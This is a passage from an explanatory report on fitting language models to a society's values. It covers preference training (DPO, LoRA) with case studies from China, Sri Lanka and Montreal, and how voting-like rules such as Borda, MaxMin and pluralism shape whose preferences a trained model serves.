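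A prompt is also worth testing before any training, because the test takes minutes and without that comparison a developer can't tell whether the training was worth doing. When Guo and colleagues told the untrained Qwen model that it was a native Chinese person familiar with the culture, its Chinese score rose to 7.94, higher than the 7.61 it reached through DPO. DPO still beat this prompt in nine of the twelve combinations, and in Arabic the prompt lowered Gemma's score from 5.33 to 4.07.

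### How far to move, what to mix in and when to stop

CARE used a β of 0.1, which sets how strongly a model is penalized for moving away from the reference model. It trained the models on the pairs three times in batches of 128, or about 35 very small updates for Chinese and 15 for Arabic. Such a short run did little damage to general performance. Llama's score on a standard English exam for models was 69.1 before training and 69.0 or 69.1 afterwards, depending on the language of the pairs. On similar exams in Arabic and Chinese, its score changed by at most 0.3 points, and in Japanese it rose by 1.4.

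A low β and many updates let a model adopt the society's preferences more fully but may weaken its general abilities, while a high β may leave its old default in place. The right value depends on how far the starting model is from what people want. A developer can train several versions and compare their answers, since the loss alone can be misleading.

Guo and colleagues report that CARE outperformed general preference data 3 to 17 times its size. The general sets were that much larger in Arabic, where they had about 2,000 pairs, and in Japanese, where the larger one had 12,900. The Chinese sets, with 1,100 to 2,000 pairs, were about the size of CARE or smaller. In Japanese, all four models did worse after training on the large general set than they did without it. In Arabic, models trained on one general set, UltraFeedback, scored within about 0.2 points of those trained on CARE, and Llama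 scored slightly higher with UltraFeedback.

The large general datasets were machine-translated from English, and their preferences came from AI models or from a rule that always preferred GPT-4's answer. CARE differed from them by using cultural questions, human judges and mostly native text, so the comparison can't show which of these explains the difference in results.

Training on just a quarter of the Chinese pairs, from about 380 questions, improved the models by as much as 74 percent, according to Guo and colleagues. That figure probably comes from one of the very small models they also tested, because the full set improved none of the four main models by more than 29 percent. Scores kept rising as pairs were added, up to the full set, so more data would probably have helped. With the number of pairs held equal, Llama did best on the local culture when half the training questions were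 about other countries.

Longer training makes general data more important. A model trained only on cultural questions for thousands of updates may start to treat every request as a cultural question. Mixing in ordinary instructions, preferably in the local language, helps it retain skills such as summarizing a letter or fixing a spreadsheet. The developer should stop training when answers to new cultural questions no longer improve, or earlier if scores on general tasks begin to fall.

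### Full fine-tuning or an adapter

In full fine-tuning, every parameter can change. The developer then needs several times the memory that running the model takes, and ends up with a complete new copy of it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters as they are and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. For a table of parameters *W* in the model, LoRA uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

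where *B* is a tall, narrow table with *r* columns, *A* is a short, wide one with *r* rows, and α controls the strength of the change. Only *B* and *A* learn. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With *r* at 16, the adapter for it holds 131,072, or 0.8 percent as many.

An adapter takes little compute to train and little space to store, and the developer can remove it to get the original model back. Because it can change the model in fewer ways, it may preserve general abilities better but learn less about a language the model handles poorly. The Sri Lankan project LKValues tried both approaches on the same model.

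### LKValues in Sri Lanka

Muthugala and colleagues built their dataset from the values in their survey of 205 people and 73,068 English-language news articles published between 2009 and 2023. GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, matched 46,717 of the articles to a value, then turned those articles into about 150,000 short situations, each with an explanation of how it supports the value. The researchers made the Sinhala version with Google Translate, using a fixed list of translations for the names of the values. The data are examples for supervised fine-tuning and contain no comparisons between answers.

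Three Sri Lankan annotators checked 100 of the matched articles and 100 of the situations. They agreed well, scoring 0.75 to 0.82 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. But these scores don't measure how many examples the annotators found wrong, and the 100 situations are less than a thousandth of all the situations.

The link to the survey is also weaker than it seems, because the keyword list for matching articles includes eight values that fewer than half the respondents had endorsed, among them peace (32 percent) and political freedom (43 percent). The wording may explain some of these low figures. In a pilot, many people rated "political freedom" as unimportant when asked about it by name but supported it when the question described a situation.

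The researchers trained the models on 120,000 examples in each language and 50,000 general instructions in Sinhala. They tested the models on 1,000 questions about value-laden situations. Each question came with two statements, and the model had to answer "A", "B", "BOTH" or "0" (neither) according to which were justifiable. Sri Lankan students of several ethnic backgrounds had validated the questions. The table gives percentages before and after training.

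| Model and method | Correct, English | Correct, Sinhala | Unusable answers, Sinhala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, full | 72.9 → 92.5 | 49.1 → 80.1 | 34.5 → 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, LoRA | 72.9 → 73.9 | 49.1 → 84.1 | 34.5 → 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 72.6 → 73.6 | 56.3 → 73.5 | 25.5 → 1.6 |
| Aya Expanse 8B, LoRA | 81.3 → 73.0 | 65.5 → 40.8 | 0 → 0 |

Much of the Qwen models' large gain in Sinhala came from learning to answer in the required format. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model gave no usable answer to a third of the Sinhala questions. Of its usable answers, 75 percent were correct, compared with 80 percent after full fine-tuning and 84 percent with LoRA. For the larger Qwen model, this share stayed at about 75 percent, so it seems to have learned almost nothing except the format.

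In English, the LoRA versions of both Qwen models may have been choosing "A" almost regardless of the question. Both models scored about 74 percent before training and with LoRA, but their macro-F1, which gives each of the four possible labels equal weight, was only 0.21 to 0.23. A model that always answers "A" and is right 74 percent of the time has an F1 score of 0.85 for "A" and zero for each of the other labels, which averages 0.21. Full fine-tuning gave a macro-F1 above 0.84, so that model had learned to tell the cases apart.

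Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from the company Cohere, already gave usable answers nearly every time, so training could not raise its score much by making more answers usable. After training, it often answered "0" when the correct answer was "A". But Sri Lankan raters' scores for its free-text explanations rose from 5.3 to 8.8 out of ten in English and from 1.8 to 5.4 in Sinhala. By contrast, the fully tuned Qwen model scored 92.5 percent on the multiple-choice test in English but only 4.5 out of ten for its explanations, barely above its score before training.

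Aya's score most likely fell because the training examples taught the models to explain why something supports a value, while the test asked them to decide whether it was justifiable. Muthugala and colleagues suggest that Aya needs longer training or a different learning rate, but they lacked the computing power to test this. They state that every model went through the data once, but their ranking also lists a separate Aya version, labelled "Epoch1" (one pass), that got only 25 percent correct, so it's unclear how long the better version trained. Aya's makers also don't list Sinhala among its supported languages. Developers can't assume that settings that worked on one model will work on another.

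### Tuning an image generator in Montreal

The same approach can work for pictures. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion XL starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Calculating the probability of a whole picture is impractical, so DPO for images instead adds noise to both pictures in a pair and measures how well the model removes it, compared with the reference model. Training rewards the model for improving on the reference model more for the preferred picture than for the rejected one.

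In *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used this method to adapt Stable Diffusion XL to what Montreal residents want from parks, streets and squares. They contacted 100 community organizations, and 30 took part over two years, including groups for disabled people, immigrants and women. In workshops, 28 people discussed photographs of the city and came up with 634 ideas about good public space. Participants and researchers merged these into six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

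Residents, architects and computer scientists together wrote 440 prompts, and GPT-4o added about 2,900. For each prompt, the generator produced up to 20 pictures, and software kept the four that were least alike. Then 18 residents compared pictures in pairs, moving a slider towards the better one on three of the six criteria. They did not judge all six because that had proved tiring. After cleaning, 35,510 comparisons remained for training.

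DPO needs one winner per pair. If a resident preferred the left picture for safety and comfort and the right one for accessibility, the left one won. A picture with steps that would keep a wheelchair user out could therefore win because the place looked safe and comfortable. The training also did not use neutral judgements.

In a final round, participants compared pictures from the tuned and the original generator. They preferred the tuned one about 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral about 1,100 times. Mushkani and colleagues give the total as 2,200, but Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), gives 2,100, which matches the sum. When participants had a preference, they chose the tuned generator 70 percent of the time, but they were neutral in about half the comparisons.

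The tuned generator drew clearer paths and more seating, but it did not reliably draw ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages. When prompted for a shopping mall with ramps, a version tuned only on accessibility added more stairs. All the training pictures came from the original generator, so if it rarely drew a proper ramp, residents had few chances to choose one. Designers could have added drawings or photographs with the missing features.

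Mushkani argues that the neutral judgements are a sign that a question needs public discussion and that developers should not try to eliminate them through training. In a separate study in the thesis, residents' rankings of real street photographs showed almost no agreement about inclusivity. But some of the neutral judgements may instead have come from the instructions, which told annotators to ignore the people in the pictures although the project defined diversity partly as the representation of different groups.

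Most participants clearly preferred the tuned generator, but two who had joined late and missed the workshops showed no clear preference for it. Two people are too few to support a conclusion, but long workshops can give participants a shared idea of good design that other residents don't have. A project of this kind should therefore also test its model with people who had no part in making it.

### Failures that show up during training

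Stereotyped answers can come from the training data. Muthugala and colleagues asked GPT-5-Mini for a blend of Buddhist ethics, constitutional principles and cultural norms. One of the resulting examples links the arrest of a businessman's widow to a "Buddhist-influenced belief in karmic accountability", and the larger tuned Qwen model produced almost the same phrase about that case. About three in ten Sri Lankans are not Buddhists. A developer can catch stereotyping early by reading answers to ordinary questions and counting how often they bring up religion, food or tradition unasked. Reference answers that describe disagreement, like CARE's on stinky tofu, should help prevent it.

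A model can flatter a whole society, just as it can flatter a user by agreeing with whatever the user believes. Every situation in LKValues supports a Sri Lankan value, because the researchers allowed no other verdict. One training example treats a university's use of the police against a student siege as supporting the value of authority. Aya's answer about the widow stressed the presumption of innocence before training, but afterwards it presented her arrest as a demonstration of the rule of law. Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out conflicts between values. Examples in which officials, families or majorities act wrongly by the society's own standards would give the model practice in criticizing them.

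Loss of general skill is easier to detect, if the developer tests for it. Supervised fine-tuning on CARE lowered Gemma's score on Japanese cultural questions from 5.09 to 3.49, so the damage can affect even the subject the model was trained on. Muthugala and colleagues added general instructions to protect their models' other abilities, but tested the models only on value-related tasks.

The hardest error to notice is mistaking cultural knowledge for values. Scores on CARE mostly reflect knowledge, because the researchers left out controversial questions. To measure values separately, a developer can set aside some pairs in which both answers are accurate and well written but favour different values, and check which answer the model assigns a higher probability during training. If the model's cultural scores rise while its choices on these pairs stay the same, it has learned facts about the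 society without changing its values.

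## Combining judgements when people disagree

When the members of a society disagree, what counts as "the society's values" depends on the rule used to combine their judgements. Two rules applied to the same judgements can favour opposite replies. Standard training on preference pairs already contains such a rule, although developers seldom state it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that every objective for training on preferences implicitly defines a way of making collective decisions. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, have examined such rules since the eighteenth century, so many of the rules' faults are well known.

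### How 60 percent of people become 98 percent of answers

Suppose 60 percent of a town's people prefer the religious reply to the bereaved user (A) and 40 percent prefer the secular one (B). The reward model fits these choices best when the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a 60 percent win for A, which requires a lead of

$$r(A)-r(B)=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}=0.405$$

RLHF and DPO then share the same ideal end point, in which the odds between the two replies are

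$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\times\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference model gives both replies equally often and the penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the exponent is 10. The odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives the religious reply about 98 percent of the time. If β is 1, the model reproduces the 60/40 split. The table shows how often the model gives the religious reply after training on these votes. The lower row uses the starting model from the earlier DPO example.

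| Starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both replies equally often | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| Gives the secular reply 55 times as often | 3% | 4% | 51% |

If the starting model were equally likely to give either answer and β were 0.1, the trained model would give the majority's preferred answer 88 percent of the time, even if the majority were only 55 percent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), calls this narrowing "preference collapse". A short training run like CARE's stops well before the end point, so it exaggerates the majority's preference less.

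Some developers make the effect stronger before training starts by collecting several judgements on each pair, keeping only the majority verdict and discarding the rest as noise. A 51 to 49 split then trains the reward model in the same way as a unanimous verdict.

### Standard training as a Borda count

The hidden rule is harder to see with three or more replies. Suppose in another town 40 percent of people rank the secular reply first, a balanced one second and the religious one last. Thirty-five percent rank them in reverse, and the other 25 percent rank the balanced reply first, the secular one second and the religious one last. The table shows how often each reply would win a comparison.

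| Reply | Against secular | Against balanced | Against religious | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | – | 40% | 65% | 52.5% |
| Balanced | 60% | – | 65% | 62.5% |
| Religious | 35% | 35% | – | 35% |

The balanced reply has the highest average, although only a quarter of the town put it first. Ranking options by this average gives the same result as a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard reward models also rank answers by Borda count whenever the training data leave out something that affected people's choices. They call this missing information "hidden context", and here it is the group each annotator belongs to.

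The proof depends on how the reward model fits its data. If it predicts too few wins for an answer, raising that answer's score improves the fit. At the best fit, therefore, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one:

$$\underset{z}{\mathrm{average}}\;\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\mathrm{Borda}(y)$$

Here *z* runs over the answers that *y* might be compared with. The left side rises with *r(y)*, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

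The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can score each answer independently of the others. It also assumes a small penalty on extreme scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists. If some answers appear more often than others, a win against a common answer counts for more. The theorem determines only the order of the scores. Solving for the scores in this town, with β at 0.1 and a starting model that is equally likely to give each reply, gives 94 percent balanced replies and 6 percent secular ones. The religious reply, the first choice of 35 percent of the town, would appear about once in 2,000 answers.

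In practice, reward models violate the assumption of independent scores, because one network has to score every answer to every prompt. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can give the lower of two scores to the answer that every annotator prefers.

Borda favours compromise, which people who want a model to avoid offence may welcome. Critics reply that it rewards blandness, and it can also overrule a majority. Suppose 55 percent of people rank the replies secular, balanced, religious, and 45 percent rank them balanced, religious, secular. The secular reply beats each of the others by 55 to 45. But its Borda average is 55 percent, while the balanced reply's is 72.5 percent, because everyone prefers balanced to religious. The fitted reward model would predict that balanced beats secular 63 percent of the time, although only 45 percent of people prefer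 balanced to secular. If the developer had left out the religious reply, which nobody ranks first, the secular reply would have won.

Near-copies distort the count too. If the candidates in this second example included nine almost identical secular replies instead of one, the secular version would come out ahead. Models often produce near-copies, so a developer could mistake this repetition for public opinion. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but it depends on how closeness is measured. A measure that treats religious and secular condolences as much the same would understate the difference that matters.

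Taking majority verdicts before training makes the reward model follow yet another rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the second example this makes secular the winner, so a step that looks like data cleaning can change which reply users across a country get.

Borda also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the town where 40 percent rank the secular reply first and the balanced reply won, the secular reply would win if three-quarters of that 40 percent pretended to like the balanced reply least. If all of them did so, the religious reply, which they like least, would win. Paid annotators who judge a few random pairs have little chance of organizing this, but a campaign group recruited for its views might try. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure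 of Alignment* (2026) examines rules that remove the incentive, in particular random dictatorship, which follows the wishes of one person drawn by lot. Nobody gains by lying under that rule, but the result depends on who is drawn.

### What choices do not reveal

A comparison records which reply someone prefers, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school pupils on college. Most of its users are well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a subsidy for poorer students, so training teaches the chatbot not to mention it. If 80 percent of pupils lost one point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20 percent gained ten, mentioning it would raise the average benefit by 1.2 points, but 80 percent of the comparisons would favour leaving it out.

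The town where 40 percent rank the secular reply first has the same problem. Suppose everyone's first choice has a value of 1, their second choice *v* and their last choice 0. The average value is then 0.40 + 0.25*v* for the secular reply and 0.25 + 0.75*v* for the balanced one, so the balanced reply is better on average only if *v* is above 0.3. If people find their second choice almost as unsatisfying as their last, the balanced reply is the wrong pick even though it is the Borda winner, and no number of comparisons between these replies would show this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can reliably recover the order of average values from such comparisons. Standard training does get the order right if individual values are spread around the average in the same way for every answer. That is plausible for small differences of taste, but not for a reply that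 most people like mildly and a few find insulting.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how large the resulting loss could be. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value that the trained model delivers, in the worst case. Each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry formula with sharpness η. The higher η is, the more reliably people choose what they value more. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

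$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

If people choose a worthless answer over a perfect one 1 percent of the time, η is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. Even the best method might then achieve only 43 percent of the highest possible average.

This loss can arise when a large group's weak preferences cancel out a small group's strong ones. Suppose 10.5 percent of people value one reply at 1 and every other reply at 0, while everyone else values that reply at 0 and the others at 0.05. The large group chooses almost at random, but its slight lean towards the other replies offsets the small group's firm preference. Every comparison therefore splits almost evenly, even though the reply that the small group wants is worth more than twice as much on average as any other.

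Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Without the penalty for straying from the reference model, Gölz and colleagues could show only that its distortion is no higher than the square of the bound, about 5.5 in this case. With the penalty, they constructed cases in which distortion grows exponentially with η. In these cases, one answer dominates the comparisons, but the reference model almost never gives it. The reward model is fitted mainly to comparisons with that answer and ranks two other answers in the wrong order. The penalty then forces the trained model to choose between those two. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

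Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without the penalty. Instead of scoring replies, it looks for a mix of replies that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote. It can still ignore a minority. If people split 60/40 between two replies and there is no penalty, it gives the majority's reply every time.

Nika Haghtalab, one of the three researchers, has since co-written a more favourable account of RLHF with Oko, Ulichney and colleagues. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* analyses a version that caps extreme scores and traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model would give. When the two match, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee. Otherwise, in a typical case, the loss grows roughly in proportion to η and to the logarithm of the largest mismatch. The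 paper's lay summary calls this loss relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

This result affects the advice to show annotators unusually varied answers, because those answers differ by design from the model's ordinary output. The advice probably still holds, since an answer ten times as common among the candidates as in the model's ordinary output has a log mismatch of only 2.3. All these figures are worst-case guarantees for a single prompt, and nobody has measured how close national projects come to them.

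Collecting better data would help more than improving the formula for combining judgements. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each person can reveal which types of people make up the population, provided the comparisons are linked to that person. Developers should therefore keep an anonymous identifier for the annotator with every judgement. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes also recording how long each choice takes, since people decide faster when they care more. The method recovered average preferences in simulations and performed well on an existing experiment about choices over time, where methods using choices alone stayed biased. However, it assumes that all annotators need the same amount of evidence before deciding, and someone reading long answers in a third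 language will be slow for reasons other than how much they care.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer may also reject the average as the goal. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train for whichever group the model currently serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

Each group *u* has its own reward model *r_u*. If nobody knows the groups in advance, the software assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts her choices, refits the models and repeats until the assignments settle. At each step of the main training, the software finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the generative model to raise that reward.

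Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on Tulu2-7B, an open chatbot, with GPT-4 playing annotators from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70 percent of the time. When that group was outnumbered two to one, accuracy fell to 49 percent, and at ten to one it fell to 42 percent, worse than guessing. After training with a single reward model on the ten-to-one data, the chatbot beat its original version in about 45 percent of comparisons judged by the minority's preferences. With MaxMin, it won 56 to 60 percent, and it also did slightly better by the majority's preferences than with the single reward model.

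However, the comparison overstates MaxMin's advantage, because its groups appear to come from evenly balanced data. Ordinary training on balanced data already gave the second group 52 to 54 percent. With 50 test prompts, the remaining gap is a handful of answers. Recruiting or weighting annotators so that small groups count equally may provide much of the benefit with little extra effort. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine preferences with less computation, notes that MaxMin needs several reward models and that balancing competing goals makes training unstable.

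*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies a similar idea to DPO without any reward models. It minimizes the largest group's loss, where "largest" refers to the loss and not to the number of people:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{g}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi;\,\mathcal{D}_g)$$

Here 𝒟_g is the set of preference pairs from group *g*. Whenever training samples a pair from a group, it multiplies that group's weight by *e* raised to a small multiple of the loss, then rescales all the weights, so groups that the model fits badly gain influence. But a group can also have a high loss because its own members disagree. If they split evenly on every pair, their average loss can't fall below 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), so the group may keep gaining weight even though the extra weight cannot help them.

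Both methods also ignore how many people each group contains, so 3 percent of a country can count for as much as the other 97. Whoever defines the groups therefore has great power over the result. MaxMin also compares scores across groups, although Bradley–Terry fixes only the gaps between scores within each group. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores would leave the model's predictions of that group's choices unchanged, but could keep the group from ever counting as the worst off. The developer has to set a common zero, for instance by measuring each group's gain over the starting model.

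Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, aim to serve every group well at once. Their method lets the model's answers depend on which groups a user belongs to, and it extends the best possible distortion guarantee to each group, even when groups overlap. Training a separate model for every combination of groups would be impractical, because ten yes-or-no characteristics produce up to 1,024 combinations.

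They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. For each group, they compared the best fixed mix of coffees with what the group received. For the worst-served group, the ratio was 1.28 after Nash learning and 1.08 with their method, where 1 is ideal. Serving all four coffees equally often, without training, gave 1.12. Training on everybody's choices raised the average but left several groups worse off than before. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at some of the data, and results for coffee may not carry over to condolences. The method also needs a user's groups as input when it answers, and these are seldom available when a new user sends a first message.

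### One answer, many answers or a choice of answers

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways for a model to represent disagreement without settling it. Under Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window (the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable), a model presents all reasonable views in its answer. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as the population would. Under steerable pluralism, the model adopts a particular perspective when a user or developer asks for one.

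Existing methods can partly achieve Overton pluralism, where an answer presents the range of reasonable views. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the argument that long chatbot answers typically include a few perspectives already. An earlier system used a separate model to write for each community and another to combine the results, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to write the whole answer. Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable, and a list can make a fringe opinion look as common as a mainstream one. Listing several views also suits a question about the ethics of euthanasia better than a message from someone in mourning.

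Zhang and colleagues found that people's scores in all five countries clustered around the balanced position, but this doesn't show that people preferred balanced answers. Each score is an average over many prompts, so someone who chose a religious reply half the time and a secular one the other half would get the same score as someone who always chose the balanced reply.

Matching the spread of opinion can serve individuals badly. If the model gives the religious reply to a random 60 percent of the first town's mourners and the secular reply to the rest, on average 52 percent of them (0.6² + 0.4²) get the reply they prefer. Always giving the religious reply would satisfy 60 percent. Matching helps when someone uses a model repeatedly, for instance to draft characters for stories, because the results don't all reflect the majority's taste. Setting β to 1 produces a match only if the starting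 model gives the competing replies equal probability. Halpern and colleagues describe another approach, which fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the observed split, then trains a model on each and samples among them.

Steerable pluralism could satisfy nearly everyone in the town if the model were given each person's preferences. A developer can train separate models or adapters for different groups of annotators and let users choose among them. This approach can also cover differences between countries. However, splitting the annotators leaves less training data for each group, and users who don't choose still need a default.

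The next table shows the results of five rules for the town where 40 percent put secular first, 25 percent balanced and 35 percent religious. The worst-off rule's result assumes that a second choice is worth 0.2. Only standard training includes a penalty, with β at 0.1 and a starting model that is equally likely to produce each of the three.

| Rule | Secular | Balanced | Religious |
|---|---|---|---|
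| Most first choices | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard training | 6% | 94% | 0.05% |
| Nash learning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Worst-off group first | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Matching first choices | 40% | 25% | 35% |

### Matching the rule to the question

A developer who wants to use different rules for different questions first has to find the prompts that divide people. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one, so that a wide range signals disagreement. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which annotators had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The answers explained 89 and 77 percent of the variation in scores when the model learned from each kind of judgement separately, but only 53 percent when it learned from both without labels showing which was which. The disagreement in this experiment came from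 mixing two sets of instructions, which is easier to detect than disagreement between two communities following the same instructions.

No voting rule is suitable for questions of fact. If 40 percent of a country's parents believed that the measles vaccine causes autism, a model trained to reproduce the spread of opinion would give the false answer in four conversations out of ten. Voting is also unsuitable for rights that no majority may override.

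A Borda-like compromise works well when everyone has to share one default and a second choice is tolerable, as with the tone of a greeting or what to wear to a funeral. The candidate answers must be varied and free of near-copies. Protecting the worst-off group makes more sense when the wrong answer badly harms a few people and the right one burdens everyone else only slightly. Examples are the Pell Grant and including a helpline number in advice to a gay teenager. For disputed moral and political questions, an answer that sets out the main views respects people who would object to any single verdict. On matters of taste, such as whether to put wine in a stew, the user can choose.

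Many prompts fall between these cases, including the bereaved user's. A balanced reply is a sensible default if religious and secular mourners both find it comforting, but a poor one if both find it empty. Rankings can't show which is true, so the developer has to ask people how much they would mind getting their second choice.

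## Serving several societies from one model

A rule for combining judgements determines the default answers for one society. A provider that serves fifty societies must also decide whether to give each its own model or use one model to produce all fifty sets of defaults. The table compares the main options.

| Approach | Data and cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights for each country | Feedback from every country, and a full copy of the model to train, store, test and update | Small countries get no version, or an outdated one |
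| Shared model with a small adapter for each country | The same feedback, but little storage | A user sent to the wrong adapter gets another country's defaults |
| One reward model for each country | Preference pairs from each country, plus a training run or several candidate answers per question | With few annotators, it learns their quirks |
| Country named in the prompt | No feedback and almost no cost | The model ignores the country or answers with a stereotype |
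| Adjustment at answering time | Survey data, and several runs of the model per answer | The survey may say little about the question asked |

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, so fifty full copies need 800 gigabytes. An adapter with 0.37 percent as many parameters takes up about 60 megabytes, so fifty adapters need 3 gigabytes. But storage is a small part of the cost. Each new base model requires fifty new rounds of training and testing, whether the versions are full copies or adapters, because an adapter fits only the model it was trained with. Separate versions are still rare. Albergotti described the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI was preparing for the government of the United Arab Emirates as among the first local implementations.

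### Training one model for everyone

The simplest approach is to train a single model on every society's data at once. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), a study from the AI company Cohere, was an early attempt to do this for harmful requests. Paid native speakers of eight languages wrote about 900 harmful prompts per language and labelled each one "global", if people anywhere would recognize the harm, or "local", if recognizing it takes knowledge of the place. Helping someone to commit suicide is a global harm. As an example of a local one, a Filipino prompt is a question about why the Badjao, an indigenous group that the education system has left out, should not be educated. About a third of the 7,419 prompts were local.

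The researchers took 50 prompts of each kind per language, had a model write variations on them, collected answers from two models, and used GPT-4 to pick the better answer in each pair. They then trained Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, on a mixture with 15 percent safety data. Supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO cut harmful answers by 54.7 percent across six languages, and the tuned model's answers to ordinary requests beat the original's 71 percent of the time.

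Training on local harms alone worked best for both local and global prompts, leaving 7.6 and 8.0 percent of answers harmful, compared with 10.6 and 12.9 percent after training on both kinds of harm. The reason is unclear. In French, local harm rose even though overall harm fell. Human raters found about twice as much harm as GPT-4 did, and by their count the share of harmful answers fell from 56.7 to 30.5 percent.

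A shared model suits this task because the societies' wishes hardly conflict. For example, nobody in France loses anything when the model refuses to insult the Badjao. But local people wrote only the prompts, and GPT-4 chose between the answers, so the model learned to respond to local harms with the kind of reply GPT-4 selected.

Some later work also combines global and local rules. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) scored models' answers to children against core safety rules and against cultural rules for China, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The prompts indicated the country, but the models did not adapt equally well to all four. Every model scored highest for Nigeria, and most scored lowest for Pakistan and India. Other researchers have studied cases in which societies want different answers.

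Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CuMA*, argue that a single set of weights trained on conflicting values drifts towards a bland average that suits nobody. Their proof covers only a model whose answers cluster around one point, but a language model can give a religious reply to some people and a secular one to others if it has some way to tell them apart. To test whether ordinary training achieves this, Sun and colleagues had models predict how people with a given profile had answered the World Values Survey.

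Their own method puts eight adapters in one model. For each piece of text, a small component called a router picks two of them based on the question and a description of the user, such as a 55-year-old Buddhist living in Thailand. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 32.4 | 31.7 |
| Profile in the prompt | 37.1 | 34.9 |
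| One shared adapter | 34.3 | 40.1 |
| Full fine-tuning, one set of weights | 45.3 | 45.5 |
| Eight adapters with a router | 50.5 | 50.6 |

When the researchers hid the user's description from the router, the Qwen version still scored 47.1. Most of its lead over the single adapter therefore came from having several adapters, and routing by person added 3.6 points. On profiles missing from the training data, the method's accuracy was 48.1 percent, while the single adapter's fell to 32.4. That matters for small groups, which may never supply enough feedback of their own. However, these results are for predicting survey answers, which is easier than writing a good condolence.

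A shared model can also apply a local preference where nothing calls for it. In *CoCoA*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to rank sikhye, a Korean rice drink, above espresso when the text mentioned a Korean dessert drink, but to treat the two evenly when it only described someone drinking alone at home. Across ten languages and four models, the share of comparisons in which the other culture's item ranked higher despite a local cue fell from 43 to 24 percent. Without a cue, the share was nearly even, at 50.2 percent. An older method for removing bias cut the Korean figure for Llama from 47 to 21 percent with a cue, but also to 22 percent without one, so the model favored Korean items even when the text gave no reason to. An even balance is a debatable target, because someone writing in Korean is probably in Korea.

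### Naming the country in the prompt

Prompting requires almost no resources, but its effect varies greatly between models. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked three models to answer a survey question as 63 different people from China, Slovakia and the United States, 100 times each. One model, from China, answered 7 on a ten-point scale for nearly all of them. The real averages were 6.4 in Slovakia, 6.7 in the United States and 2.8 in China, so its answers were furthest from Chinese opinion.

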